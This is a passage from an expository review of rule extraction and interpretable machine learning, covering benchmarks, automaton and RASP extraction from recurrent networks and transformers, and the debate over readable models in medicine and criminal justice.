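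### The best opaque models have improved

Until recently, boosted trees such as XGBoost were the usual standard for tables. They are now outperformed by tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones. These models take the labeled rows of a new table as input and predict the missing labels without further training. According to *TabTune* (2025), they are usually 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one of these models, TabPFN, scored an average of 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, and XGBoost scored 0.828.

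The choice of datasets can affect such results. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) screened 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51. They excluded duplicates, data with leaks and data generated by a fixed function. The last of these criteria would probably exclude the board games above. They rank models by Elo, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%.

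*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) rates 41 methods on a larger benchmark of 142 datasets. The table compares the top method, a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular, with boosted trees and linear models. For each method listed, the excess error columns show how much lower the error of each dataset's best method was, on average.

| Method | Elo, predicting numbers | Excess error | Elo, predicting classes | Excess error |
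|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,498 | 3.5% | 1,405 | 9.7% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned ensemble | 1,182 | 9.1% | 1,169 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,000 | 12.3% | 1,000 | 26.1% |
| Linear models, tuned ensemble | 793 | 24.5% | 949 | 31.0% |

Based on these ratings, Kumo-Tabular should beat the linear models on about 98% of datasets when predicting numbers and 93% when predicting classes. The gap overstates how much readability reduces performance, because the 41 methods include no additive models or rule sets, and linear models are among the simplest available.

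The rule learner matched XGBoost in the 14-dataset comparison, but the best opaque models have since moved a few points ahead of XGBoost. If the rule learner still performs about as well as XGBoost on newer benchmarks, it now trails those models by perhaps two to four points. This is only a rough inference, since the studies used different datasets and measures.

### Bern2Edge

*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from small networks and runs them on FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can configure. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a smooth, learned curve. Software cuts this curve into segments at its peaks, its low points and the points where its curvature changes direction, and also at regular intervals.

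Each rule has up to three conditions, each requiring a neuron's weighted sum to fall within one segment. The rule assigns the class that the network most often predicts when its conditions hold. A search then picks a small set of rules that covers many training examples, and a shallow decision tree classifies the examples that no rule covers.

The main test, on the Adult dataset, is to predict from 14 columns of census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The table shows results for three of the five networks, each with a smaller and a larger set of rules.

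| Hidden units | Network accuracy | Rules | Cases covered | Reported accuracy on covered cases | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 84.4% | 45 | 84.9% | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| 32 | 84.4% | 53 | 94.0% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| 128 | 84.6% | 61 | 89.5% | 85.9% | 82.8% |
| 128 | 84.6% | 85 | 95.8% | 85.3% | 82.0% |
| 16, then 8 | 84.3% | 29 | 84.0% | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| 16, then 8 | 84.3% | 39 | 89.9% | 86.3% | 82.3% |

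The rules' total accuracy is 1.2 to 2.6 points below the network's. For all five networks, the larger rule set covered more cases but had lower total accuracy. The paper's text describes the opposite relationship, which its own table doesn't support.

The rules are also less readable than one would expect from their number, because each condition is a range for a weighted sum of up to seven columns, which is harder to interpret than a condition such as "age > 40".

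Running the 29 rules takes 30 of the chip's multiplier units and 151 clock cycles, compared with 273 units and 40,305 cycles for the large network that trained the small ones. Most of the savings come from using a small network rather than from using rules. A network with 16 hidden units needs 69 multipliers and only 70 cycles, and it matches the large network's accuracy of 84.6%. The rules use fewer multipliers than that small network but are slower and about 1.5 points less accurate.

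Rules make some guarantees easier to prove. On data from a gamma-ray telescope, Gamal El-Din and colleagues tried to prove that answers would stay the same if each measurement changed by up to 5% of its standard deviation. They succeeded for 42.7% of the rules' answers and 16.0% of the network's, using only cases that the rules covered and answered correctly.

### Why accuracy on covered cases flatters a rule set

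The 45 rules in the table have a reported accuracy of 87.2% on the cases they cover, compared with about 86.7% for the network on the same cases. The network's figure is inferred from its accuracy of 84.4% on all cases and 71.9% on the cases the rules leave out. Comparing the rules' 87.2% with the network's overall 84.4% would be unfair, because the rules cover the easier cases.

Another test suggests that the rules are less accurate than the network even on the cases they cover. When Gamal El-Din and colleagues let the network answer all the uncovered cases, total accuracy was 82.9%, 1.5 points below the network alone. The combined system and the network alone give the same answers on the uncovered cases, so the whole loss must come from the covered ones, where the rules must be about 1.8 points less accurate than the network.

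This contradicts the reported 87.2%, and other figures in the table are also inconsistent. If 85 rules were right on 85.3% of the 95.8% of cases they cover, they would get 81.7% of all cases right. The reported total accuracy is 82.0%, so the decision tree would have to be right on only about 7% of the remaining 4.2% of cases, far worse than guessing. Total accuracy is the safer measure of any loss of capability, because a rule set can't raise it just by leaving out hard cases.

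A model that doesn't cover every case can still be useful if a person handles the rest. When Gamal El-Din and colleagues trained on income data from California and tested on other states, coverage fell from 90.1% to 85.8% of cases. An operator could take such a fall as a warning that the data had changed.

### Networks made of logic gates

Images are harder to handle with rules because a single pixel carries little information about what a picture shows. In 2022, Petersen and colleagues introduced differentiable logic gate networks. Each unit takes two bits and applies one of the 16 possible logical functions to them, such as AND, OR or XOR (which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1). The connections are random and fixed, so training only chooses each unit's function.

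Each function has a soft version that also accepts values between 0 and 1. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. As in Friedman and colleagues' transformer programs, each unit uses a weighted mixture of its options during training and keeps only the one with the largest weight afterwards. For example, on the inputs 0.8 and 0.5, AND gives 0.4 and OR gives 0.9, so a unit that gives AND a weight of 0.6 and OR a weight of 0.4 outputs 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6 during training. The final layer has a group of bits for each class, and the network predicts the class whose group contains the most 1s.

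Networks of logic gates are very fast because processors can apply a logical operation to many bits at once. A network built by Petersen and colleagues classified more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core. Their largest network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photos in ten classes, had about five million gates but classified only about 62% of the images correctly.

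"Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks" (2024) introduced a network that applies the same small trees of logic gates across the whole image, as convolutional networks do with their weights. It reached 86.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates. Ordinary convolutional networks from 2015 reached about 93%, so the gate network makes roughly twice as many errors. However, it was more accurate than earlier networks built for similarly cheap hardware, and 29 times smaller.

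Logic gate networks lose some accuracy when their gates are made discrete after training. In 2025, Yousefi and colleagues reported that almost half of such a network could remain unused and that training on CIFAR-10 could take days to weeks. By adding random noise to the choice of gates during training, they reduced this drop in accuracy by 98% and made training 4.5 times faster. This improvement doesn't close the gap to ordinary convolutional networks.

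### Whether anyone can read millions of gates

A trained gate network is an explicit program made of exactly defined gates. The circuit is the deployed model, so its fidelity is perfect, and software can simplify it or check some of its properties. But a person reading one gate per second would need almost two years to read 61 million gates, and would learn little from each one because the bits that pass between gates have no names. Such a network doesn't allow rule extraction by the definition used here, because a person can't read its rules.

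The rule learner has a milder version of the same problem, because its conditions on the fashion images concern the brightness of individual pixels. It did about as well as XGBoost on those images, but the comparison included no convolutional network, so it doesn't measure the gap to the kind of model people normally use for images. Concept bottleneck models give the rules more meaningful inputs, such as wing color, but an ordinary network has to compute those inputs.

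### Programs and trees that control machines

In control, a policy is a function that chooses an action in each situation. Verma and colleagues (2018) wrote policies for a racing simulator in a small programming language. Their programs used simple conditions to choose between standard controllers, which set the steering or acceleration from the current error, its running total and its recent change. They first trained a neural policy, then searched for a program that chose similar actions.

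The program drove slower laps than the neural policy, but it drove more smoothly and transferred better to tracks that neither had seen in training. As with length generalization, the constrained policy was less capable in familiar conditions but more capable in unfamiliar ones.

Also in 2018, Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to copy a neural policy. The tree controls the system, the neural policy labels each situation that arises with the action it would have taken, and the method trains a new tree on all the labels so far. VIPER gives more weight in training to situations where a mistake could lose more points. If the best action is worth 10 points and the worst 9.9, a mistake loses at most 0.1 points. If the worst is worth −5, a mistake can lose 15 points, so that situation gets 150 times the weight.

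The trees earned the same rewards as the networks they copied. A tree divides all possible situations into regions and assigns one action to each, so software can check the regions one by one when the system's motion is simple enough. Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses a toy version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. For a fuller version of Pong, they could prove that small changes to the input would not change the tree's action.

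A decision tree that copies a network well on average can still make serious mistakes when it chooses the actions. In 2024, Marton and colleagues avoided the copying step by training a tree directly on the rewards. Tree methods like these depend on having a few meaningful inputs. In Pong, for example, VIPER's tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, not the pixels on the screen.

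Handwritten rules can also hold up well when conditions change. He and Liu (2026), in *NSMA*, studied programs that choose the quality of streaming video as network speed varies. Two learned policies clearly outperformed a rule-based controller on the training data, but they lost their lead when He and Liu shuffled the order of the speeds, keeping the average and variation the same. He and Liu then fed the controller's decision into a new neural policy, without extracting any rules. This policy outperformed both the rules and earlier learned policies on eight unfamiliar datasets, but people can't read it as they can the rules.

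### Discreteness and brevity have separate costs

A short rule set differs from an ordinary network in that its parts are discrete and there are few of them. Comparing an ordinary model with a discrete one of any length isolates the loss of capability from discreteness, and comparing the long discrete model with a short one isolates the further loss from brevity.

On tables, discreteness seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, and apparent losses may come from failures of training. Concept Rule Sets, an earlier network that also learned ANDs and ORs, scored 5% on the human-activity dataset in the 14-dataset comparison, while the Rule-based Representation Learner scored 99%. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to the earlier design's activation functions and training method.

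The effect of using fewer rules on accuracy varies across tabular datasets. Six rules were enough for the Alzheimer's data. On the telescope data, Bern2Edge's accuracy fell from 84.4% with 44 rules to 82.8% with 24. On Adult, smaller rule sets had higher total accuracy because the decision tree handled the remaining cases better than the extra rules did.

How much accuracy a model loses by keeping its rules short also depends on how those rules can combine conditions. For example, a rule that requires at least one condition from each of ten pairs can be written in two equally discrete and equally accurate ways. An AND of ten ORs mentions 20 conditions, while a list of alternatives, each with one condition from every pair, needs 1,024 alternatives and mentions 10,240 conditions.

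On CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap of about seven points remains even with 61 million gates, so it can't be caused by keeping the circuit short. Such large circuits are difficult to train, which may explain some of the gap. A circuit short enough to read would presumably lose far more accuracy, and nobody has found one that comes close to the large circuit's accuracy.

In the control tasks, both losses in capability can be close to zero, partly because many different policies earn the same reward. This resembles the Rashomon-set argument that a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. But the tasks also provide inputs that make short rules possible. In Pong, when the positions of the ball and paddle are given, a rule can be as simple as "if the ball is above the paddle, move up". If the input were only pixels, the ball would have to be located before such a rule could be applied.

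## Extracting rules from ordinary networks after training

Extracting rules after training does not change the network, so it does not reduce capability. If the extracted rules are complete and faithful, there is little reason to accept a loss of capability from a special design. Researchers have come close to extracting such rules from small recurrent networks and small transformers trained on a single task, but not from a whole language model.

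### Extraction by queries and counterexamples

The clustering methods described earlier depend on how a network arranges its hidden states, and they worked poorly on LSTMs and GRUs. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) relies mainly on the network's outputs. It uses L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton by querying a teacher about whether a particular string belongs to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

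Suppose the teacher is a network that has learned to accept strings with an odd number of 1s. It accepts "1" but not the empty string, so L* assigns these two strings to different states. Adding a 0 to either leaves the output unchanged and adding a 1 reverses it, so L* proposes the two-state parity automaton. If the network misclassifies some longer string, that string is a counterexample, and L* adds states to reproduce the mistake, since the automaton has to match the network rather than the correct rule.

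Running the network answers the first kind of question. The second is probably intractable, so Weiss and colleagues approximate it. They divide the space of hidden states into regions, starting with one, and treat the regions as the states of a rough second automaton. They step through this automaton and the proposed one in parallel. When the two classify a string differently, the researchers run the network on it. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the rough one is wrong, they split a region in two and start the comparison again.

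Every state in the final automaton is there because of the network's output on an actual string. But agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network. For some networks, the search takes a long time and produces automata with more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues limit the search and keep the last automaton proposed.

Some GRUs and LSTMs scored 100% on both training and test strings, but the method quickly found other strings that these networks misclassified, which showed that they had not learned the intended rule.

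### Simple networks can yield exact automata

In the 2018 comparison by Wang and colleagues, simple recurrent networks never yielded a correct automaton for Tomita grammars 5 and 6. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, report 100% fidelity on all seven grammars with the same kind of network. They record the network's hidden states on a set of strings and arrange the strings in a tree that branches at each symbol. They then merge nodes with the same output whose hidden states point in similar directions. The resulting automata have one to four states.

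The figures for grammar 6 appear inconsistent. The network has an accuracy of 99.89%, so a correct automaton should disagree with it on 0.11% of strings. The two percentages probably differ because of rounding or because they come from different test strings.

Slimi and colleagues also trained networks on sequences of numbers between −10 and 10, where the sign of each number serves as the symbol. Fidelity was again 100%, but they had to specify in advance how to divide the numbers into classes. Their results suggest that part of the advantage of second-order networks in the earlier comparison came from the extraction method rather than the networks.

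### From hidden states to a formula

A table of transitions can be long even when a short formula would describe it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present MIPS, a method that turns a trained recurrent network into a Python program in four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that performs the task with 100% test accuracy.
2. Change the coordinates of the hidden state to make the weight matrices simpler, and round weights that are almost whole numbers.
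3. Cluster the hidden states and match each cluster to a set of integers or bits.
4. Search for a short formula that reproduces the resulting tables.

In the third step, if the hidden states were at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps between them would all be multiples of 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 would give the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. To convert hidden states to bits, MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to bit strings and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways for two bits and 40,320 for three, but about 21 trillion for four.

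In the network for binary addition, the hidden states form four clusters, which represent an output digit and a carry. With clearer variable names, the central lines of the extracted program are:

```
digit      = x ^ y ^ carry
next_carry = x + y + carry > 1
```

Here x and y are the current digits, and ^ outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the schoolbook method of addition. Michaud and colleagues used verification software to prove that the program adds binary numbers of any length.

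MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had left out any task that the networks could not learn perfectly, so all 30 failures came from extraction.

| Kind of task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers, digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Running sum modulo m | m = 3 | m = 4 to 8 |
| Parity | Last two or three bits, whole string | Last four bits |
| Summarize a list of numbers | Sum of all, sums of the last 2 to 7 | Minimum, maximum, most frequent |
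| Simulate motion | Free motion, gravity, spring | Magnetic field |

MIPS failed on some tasks because noise in the hidden states made a few table entries wrong, which kept the automatic search from finding a formula that a person could still guess. On others, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stored information as a continuous quantity, so its hidden states did not form a finite set. MIPS also failed on a running sum modulo 4, which has a short rule because it needs only four states. Either the network learned something more complicated or MIPS missed the rule.

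MIPS is also only partly post-hoc, because it chooses the smallest network that works. That restriction does not reduce capability on these tasks, but Michaud and colleagues leave scaling to much larger networks for future work.

### Translating a transformer into RASP

Compiled transformers and the Discrete Transformer of Zhang and colleagues were built to correspond to programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from small transformers with the ordinary GPT-2 design and standard training.

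Layer normalization divides the residual stream by its standard deviation, which changes with the input, so the operation isn't linear. For their translation, Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed multiplier can replace the division without changing the transformer's outputs. They prove that, if this holds exactly, a program in their dialect of RASP computes the same outputs as the transformer on every input up to the transformer's maximum length.

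In the proof, each attention head adds its output to the residual stream, which is therefore a sum of contributions from different paths. For example, a head in the second layer may copy something that a head in the first layer copied from the input. The program has a separate variable for each path. Most variables have one entry per symbol or one entry per position, so they are easier to read than the mixed directions of the residual stream. The feed-forward layers become functions that the program applies at each position.

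The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. With four heads per layer, the version Huang and colleagues use to count lines has 2 variables at the input, 20 after one layer and 20,000 after four. Each head also needs an operation for every pair of variables. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer transformer becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer one becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

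Huang and colleagues then remove the parts of the program that have little effect on its output. They put trainable gates on the program's connections and train as many gates as possible to close while keeping the outputs similar to the transformer's. They do this in stages to avoid writing out the full program. Next, they try to replace each remaining function and matrix with a simple operation from a library, such as "same symbol" or "previous position". If no operation fits a matrix, they look for a sparse version with whole-number entries. If none fits a function, a person inspects its inputs and outputs.

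Both programs for the most frequent character shrink to the same three lines, which calculate how common each character is and output the most common one. Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program matches the transformer's predictions at every position in at least 90% of inputs.

### A program for copying a string

One transformer learned to copy a list in which every number is different. With clearer names, and without the parts that handle the start and end of the list, the extracted program is:

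```
s1       = select(k=pos, q=pos, op="k == q-1")
previous = aggregate(s1, token)
s2       = select(k=previous, q=token, op="k == q")
output   = aggregate(s2, token)
```

The first two lines label each position with the symbol just before it. The last two find the earlier position whose label matches the current symbol and copy the symbol at that position. For example, if the input is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the transformer has already written 14 and 23, the current symbol is 23. The position labeled 23 contains 6, so the program outputs 6.

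Researchers had already found attention heads that work this way, called induction heads, by analyzing transformers manually. Here the method produced the description automatically.

### Extraction succeeds mostly where the network generalizes

Huang and colleagues trained the transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one transformer generalized to the longer inputs. In the main set of models for these tasks, extraction succeeded in all the models that were at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols, and no others.

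| Task and model | Accuracy, up to 50 symbols | Accuracy, 101–150 symbols | Program extracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy different numbers, 2 layers | 100% | 99.1% | Yes |
| Copy different numbers, 4 layers | 100% | 0% | No |
| Count from one number to another, 2 layers | 100% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Count from one number to another, 1 layer | 100% | 0% | No |
| Parity, 4 layers | 93.9% | 63.2% | No |
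| Binary addition, 4 layers | 50.0% | 0% | No |

They also trained transformers on 17 languages that finite automata can recognize. Extraction succeeded on nine of the 14 languages where the transformers generalized and on none of the other three.

The transformers failed to generalize on tasks including parity and Tomita grammars 5 and 6. Second-order recurrent networks learned the two Tomita grammars and yielded correct automata. On such tasks, extracting rules from a trained transformer can't replace the recurrent design, because the transformer hasn't learned a rule that holds at every length.

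### Whether extractability shows that a network has learned a rule

Rules can be extracted from one transformer but not from another with the same design, so extractability doesn't depend on design alone. Huang and colleagues trained ten transformers, identical except for their random seeds, to copy lists. Seven generalized, and extraction produced programs for seven. Extractability also changes during training. At one checkpoint, a copying model was 99.4% accurate on inputs of up to 50 symbols but only 50.8% accurate on the longest ones. Extraction failed at that checkpoint but succeeded on the finished model.

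A similar change occurs in recurrent networks. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained an ordinary network with 100 hidden units on the parity of every string of up to ten bits, and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. The automaton first grew into a tree with a separate state for each string (a full tree would have 2,047), which amounts to memorizing the answers. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once the automaton became finite, meaning that every transition led to an existing state, the network gave correct answers on strings of every length tested, up to 10,000 bits.

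Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. If two hidden states should lead to the same outputs and one already leads to the correct ones, moving the other closer to it reduces the error. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every possible future output. The final automaton still had redundant states, but a standard procedure reduced it to the two-state parity automaton. The merging required enough training data and small initial weights. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction, the attention patterns merged but the hidden states did not.

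Extractability is therefore evidence that a network has learned a general rule, but it isn't a reliable test. Transformers generalized on 14 languages, but extraction failed on five of them because the fixed multiplier could not replace layer normalization. Of ten models trained with different random seeds to find the most common bit in each of three interleaved strings, none generalized, but two yielded programs. On a harder copying task, all ten models generalized, but only seven yielded programs.

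Huang and colleagues' measure of agreement could also exaggerate the connection. They compare the program and the transformer on inputs of up to 150 symbols, and a transformer that follows a clear rule up to 50 symbols but behaves erratically afterwards would be hard to match. They therefore repeated the first stages of extraction using only the training lengths, on six models that were almost perfect at those lengths and poor on longer inputs. Three of the models could then be simplified. The other three still could not, and agreement for them was close to zero even on inputs that the models handled almost perfectly.

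A special design retains an advantage when a network has learned only rules of thumb. Friedman, Wettig and Chen's Transformer Programs can still be converted into code in that case, while it may not be possible to extract a program from an ordinary transformer.

### Rules for attention features in a language model

Huang and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a whole language model as a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied. The model may still contain short programs for particular tasks, such as the copying program above. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that methods for recovering programs and for proving that a circuit matches its model currently work only on small models.

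Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extract rules for small parts of an existing language model, the smallest version of GPT-2. They use sparse autoencoders to find features in the inputs and outputs of each attention head, and then look for rules that predict when an output feature is active. They describe three kinds of rule:

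- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one item occurs somewhere before another, such as "If" before "then".
- An absence rule suppresses a feature. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "://" comes before "com", but the word "twitter" earlier in the text weakens it.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature tends to become more active when "games" appears several times.

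Friedman and colleagues extract skip-gram rules from the weights by giving each pair of input features two scores. The first measures how strongly the feature at the current word directs attention to the feature at an earlier word, and the second measures how much the earlier feature then promotes a given output feature. If both scores are positive, the pair forms a rule. They consider 10,000 pairs for each output feature and rank them either by these scores or by their estimated effect on a small sample of text.

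They report that most features can be described well with about 100 skip-gram rules each. In later layers, features need more rules and the rules fit less well. Absence rules are common, though the paper's figures range from over a quarter of features to a majority. Between 5% and 25% of the passages that match a skip-gram rule also contain something that suppresses the feature, so a list of skip-gram rules alone would often mislead.

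The test of these rules is fairly easy. For each feature, it uses the 100 passages that activate the feature most strongly and 100 that don't activate it at all. A rule only has to separate these two groups, not predict how active the feature is or handle borderline passages.

The extracted rules are also far from a complete program. Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. At 100 rules per feature, that sample alone would need 1.44 million rules. The feed-forward layers need their own description, and rules beyond the first layer refer to features rather than words.

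### Simplified stand-ins on unfamiliar data

A simplified version of a network can match it closely on familiar inputs and still misrepresent it on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by replacing one part of a transformer with a simpler version and comparing the modified model's predictions with the original's.

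They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 kinds of brackets nested up to 10 deep. For each closing bracket, the second attention layer has to find the matching opening bracket. They simplified the keys and queries that control this attention, either by reducing them to a few dimensions or by replacing each one with the center of its cluster. Both simplifications used a sample of 1,000 training strings.

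With only four dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often gave different answers. It seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost the finer differences that the original needs to generalize.

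Studying only a simplified version can also lead a person to overestimate the original network. In another version, Friedman and colleagues made the attention head use only the position with the highest score. This version matched the original on new arrangements and did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where the original was about 75% accurate.

The same problem appeared in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time, the original and simplified models agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that appears to copy words from earlier in the code. Simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Agreement did not clearly drop on more deeply nested Java code,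 perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

Fidelity on familiar data is therefore weak evidence of how well extracted rules describe a network on other data. Huang and colleagues only partly avoid this problem. They checked agreement on inputs up to three times the training length, but they also used inputs of those lengths to extract the programs, so their results don't show whether a program extracted only from short inputs would predict the transformer's behavior on long ones.

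### A test with known hidden states

Even a correct table of transitions may reveal little about what a network has learned. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a machine with four hidden states. The machine moves between states at random with known probabilities and outputs a symbol in each. After training, X sorted each transformer's activations into four clusters, counted the transitions between them and compared the result with the true probabilities.

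The table shows how far the extracted probabilities were from the true ones, where 0 is a perfect match. The conditions differ in how clearly each symbol reveals the hidden state.

| Condition | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

In the easy condition, an untrained transformer gave almost as good a table as a trained one, presumably because the symbols reveal so much about the state. Without this comparison, the table would have looked like something the transformer had learned. Training clearly improved the match only in the medium condition.

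The clusters affected the trained transformers' outputs. In the easy condition, when X replaced an activation with the average for a chosen state, the distance between the transformer's prediction and the correct one for that state fell from 0.785 to 0.323. Using the average for a wrong state raised the distance to 0.938.

In the hard condition, the extracted table was no better than one made from random states, yet the transformers predicted the next symbol almost as well as is mathematically possible. When symbols carry little information about the state, the best predictor must track the probability of each of the four states. These probabilities vary continuously, and sorting the activations into four clusters discards most of that information.

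## Whether safety-critical deployments should accept the cost

Post-hoc extraction rarely gives complete and faithful rules, so a hospital or aircraft maker that wants readable rules usually has to choose a readable model from the start. If that model is less accurate, people may die as a result, but a dangerous fault may go unnoticed in a more accurate model that nobody can read. Researchers studying pneumonia in the 1990s faced this choice.

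### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of patient features. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

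A less accurate but readable rule learner found that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that lowered their risk.

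The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. They knew how to correct this, for example by retraining without those patients, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

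Caruana and colleagues later trained readable additive models on the records of 14,199 of these patients, 10.86% of whom died. One model adds up 46 terms for individual features and 10 for pairs of features. They also tested the method on a much larger set of records by predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
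| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On the pneumonia dataset in the table, the neural networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02. The additive model with pairs beats it by 0.014, so most of the original team's loss in accuracy came from using a readable model that was too simple.

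The additive model again linked asthma to lower risk. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, probably because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The original team had missed these last two patterns. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old rule learner had no rule about chest pain, although the neural networks had probably learned that pattern too. Nobody extracted any of these rules from the networks, so the readable models revealed faults in the data but only suggested what the networks had learned.

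A readable model can also have too many terms for a person to review them all. The model that predicts hospital readmission has 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues examined three patients, looking only at the six terms that added most to each one's predicted risk.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the asthma rule. The asthma patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so the rule made predictions more accurate on both. Correcting it would probably lower the test score.

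### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models, and calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate. Rudin reports that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the columns of a table have clear meanings and analysts prepare the data well.

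Rudin also argues that readability can raise accuracy. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the performance of the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data was generated. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark that compares models on fixed data can't measure this benefit.

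The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules based only on age and past crimes is equally accurate. If people make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73). COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they could see such an omission at once in a short list of rules.

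Rudin rejects the compromise of deploying an opaque model with a separate explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a user can't tell which those are. It may also reach the same outputs using different features. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data Rudin studied, an explanation that uses race could closely imitate a model that doesn't. Rudin adds that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, one could deploy the explanation and discard the model. The extracted controllers with equivalence proofs described earlier are an example, although a set of rules that matches perfectly can be too long for anyone to follow.

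This argument's weak point is its scope, since most of the evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns. Even on those tables, the best opaque models have recently outperformed the boosted trees that readable models had matched by a few points. For images, Rudin claims only that designers can add some forms of readability without losing accuracy. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might require an opaque model but reports never having encountered such a task.

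*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) likewise accepts opaque models for high-stakes decisions only when "absolutely necessary", and says that most people never try to build a readable one. A more modest rule, which is easier to defend, is that anyone who wants to deploy an opaque model should first make a serious attempt at a readable one and report the difference.

### The argument for tested accuracy

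The opposing view in medical ethics is that reliable results can matter more than an explanation of how a system produces them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Doctors use both because experience and testing have shown that they work.

Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved the theory. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because these participants had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because its reasoning sounds plausible repeats the mistake and leaves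 some patients undiagnosed.

Defenders of this view argue that the pneumonia model correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and that a hospital could have used it to find patients who needed more care than they were getting. In their view, the mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home. They would approve a model only for the task researchers have tested it on, preferably in a trial that measures what happens to patients.

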